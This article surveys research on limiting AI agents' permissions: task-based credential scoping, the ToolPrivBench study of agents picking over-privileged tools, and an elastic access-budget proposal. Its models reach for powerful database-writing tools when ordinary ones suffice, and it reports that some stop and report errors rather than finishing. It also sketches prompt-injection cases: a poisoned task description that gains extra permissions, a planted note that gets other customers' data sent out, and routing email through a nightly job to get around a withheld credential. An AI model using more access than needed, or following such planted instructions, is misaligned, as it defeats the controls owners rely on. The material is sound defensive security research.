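Progent and AC4A let an agent request any tool, then check each request. Another approach is to decide which permissions an agent's task needs before it starts, and give it credentials for only those. Companies usually give employees access by role instead, because somebody would otherwise have to change a person's access every time they began a new task. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions.

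Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tests a system that grants a permission only if it passes three checks. Suppose a finance agent has to look up an overdue invoice and email the customer:

- **Role:** the finance department must be allowed to have the permission.
- **Task:** a classifier, here a small language model, must predict from the description that the task needs it.
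- **Combination:** no rule may forbid it alongside the other permissions. One rule forbids combining database access with external email, but finance is one of the four departments it exempts.

Noyan used 600 tasks at an invented company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. He trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The comparison was an agent with all 15 permissions:

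| Checks applied | Weighted access removed | Tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Role** | 27.9% | 2% |
| **Task** | 84.2% | 21% |
| **Role and task** | 84.4% | 23% |
| **Role, task and combination** | 84.4% | 23% |

The difference between 27.9% and 84.4% shows how much of the access granted by a role goes unused in any one task. But the first column counts every removed permission as an improvement, even one the agent needed, so it has to be read with the second. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding the role check to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 points, but only by taking needed permissions away from two more tasks.

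Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have an average precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten permissions it granted were needed. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested as an alternative classifier, came close to the first, leaving 11% of tasks without a needed permission, but it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they didn't need.

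Some of the remaining errors come from permissions that are too broad. One permission lets the agent read the whole database, whether it needs a product list or customers' bank details. A better classifier can't separate those two cases until the company splits the permission.

The rules against combining certain permissions never took effect in the main test because the classifier hadn't granted any forbidden pairs. Noyan also tried the rules without the classifier, as a backup. They removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions and lost it because the department's role included the other. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only after an agent has used the first, but hasn't tested this.

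All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show how well the system resists attack. The classifier relies on the task description, and an attacker who can influence that description may be able to get extra permissions. A triage agent that GitHub starts when somebody opens an issue would be vulnerable if the issue were part of the task description.

### What withholding a credential prevents

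Noyan argues that if an agent never receives a credential, nobody can make the agent misuse it, however clever the agent or the attacker is. This is true of that credential. Withholding it has an advantage over instructing the agent not to use a tool, because an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore the instruction.

An agent without a credential may still be able to do what the credential was for. Suppose the finance agent has no permission to send external email but can write to a folder, and another program emails the folder's contents to customers every night. The agent can send email through that program. Withholding the credential removes a permission, but the authority may remain, as it did when Cline's triage agent shared a cache with the publishing job. An agent may also find a credential in the data it reads, as the attackers did in Cloudflare's support cases.

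Even perfectly chosen permissions can be dangerous in combination when the task requires all of them. The agent that emails a customer about an invoice needs both the database and external email. A malicious note in the customer's record could contain an instruction to attach other customers' details, and the agent would already have every permission needed to follow it. CaMeL could prevent this with a policy on who may receive those details. Task-scoped permissions therefore work well with CaMeL, because they limit which tools the agent can use, while CaMeL limits what data may go into those tools.

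### Showing an agent how powerful its tools are

An agent often has several tools that could do the same job, and may choose a much more powerful one than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced a test of this, ToolPrivBench, with 544 scenarios. In one, an agent must change an employee's manager in a company's records. Three ordinary tools, which follow the normal checks, can do this, and so can three powerful ones, such as one that writes directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works.

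Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all the scenarios on eight models. In one condition, they labelled each tool with the kind of access it used and a cost from 1 to 10. In another, they instructed the model to follow least privilege and retry a failed tool before using a stronger one. A third condition combined the two. Nothing stopped the model from ignoring the labels or the instruction. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B:

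| | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones** | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| **Used a powerful tool at any point** | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| **Finished without a powerful tool** | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |

The first row makes the labels look more effective than they were. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without help, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching to a powerful one. It retried the first tool, which then worked, only when it had both the labels and the instruction. On four of the eight models, most of the improvement from labels alone was this kind of delay in switching.

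The labels themselves had some effect. When the researchers replaced them with response times in the same format, none of the models became less likely to use a powerful tool too early. They also randomized some of the labels for two models, and most of the benefit remained even when 30% were random.

The best condition differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 finished more scenarios without using a powerful tool when given the instruction alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used powerful tools in any condition, but it often stopped and reported the errors instead of finishing the job. For five of the eight models, even the best condition led to safe completion less than a third of the time. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that adding labels to enforced limits takes little effort, but that labels can't replace those limits.

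When every tool worked the first time, two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. A company could therefore reduce unnecessary use of powerful tools by making its ordinary ones more reliable. It could also withhold the powerful tools if it knew in advance that the job wouldn't need them.

### Giving an agent a budget for access

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose letting an agent's access grow and shrink as it works. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With a common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarizing the issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. But the user may then ask it to fix a program there, which a read-only token would not allow.

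Under the proposal, the agent starts with very little access and borrows more when it needs it, up to a limit set by its owner. It pays for borrowed access from a budget that refills over time, and the access expires automatically. The agent can see the price of each option while it plans, so it can choose a cheaper one or return access early. A separate system issues the credentials and enforces the limits even if the agent ignores the prices.

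The price depends partly on how powerful the access is. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. It also depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate or change things outside. If the agent has had a fraction *φ* of the combination, the multiplier is

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

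An agent with one of the three elements gets a multiplier of 1.5, and an agent with two gets 3. The system refuses any request that would give an agent all three. Giving up access to sensitive data before asking for a way to send messages doesn't lift this restriction, because the data may still be in the model's context. The restriction lasts until the system discards that context.

This is stricter than an ordinary time limit, which ends an agent's access to a file but doesn't stop it from using what it already read. It would also forbid useful work, such as Priya's assistant reading her mail and then sending a reply, because her mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers. The proposal hasn't been tested, so nobody knows whether agents would plan sensibly around the prices or how often they would run out of budget.

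### Approvals, policies and what to measure

When any of these systems refuses something the user wants, someone has to step in, and the obvious person is the user. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Those users weren't necessarily careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable, but they answered many prompts for each one they refused, which makes it easy to stop reading them.

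Prompting the user less often requires better policies, which somebody has to write. CaMeL needs rules for the tools in each setting. Noyan wrote only three rules about combinations of permissions, but had to work out which departments were exceptions to each. When he left the exceptions out, the share of tasks missing a permission rose from 23% to 28%. A real company has more departments to check, and their work changes, so the exceptions would need updating.

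*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, recommends that evaluations measure the attacks a system stops. It recommends that they also measure wrongly refused actions, the burden on users, delays, how well the system works with an organization's existing access controls, and whether it preserves records for later audits.

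The experiments above cover only part of this list. Sharma and colleagues measured wrongly refused actions, and Noyan's 23% roughly indicates how often somebody would have to intervene. But Noyan didn't measure the delay his classifier adds. AgentDojo has no real users, so a test based on it can show that CaMeL refuses to change the rent, but not whether a tenant would check with the landlord before overriding the refusal.
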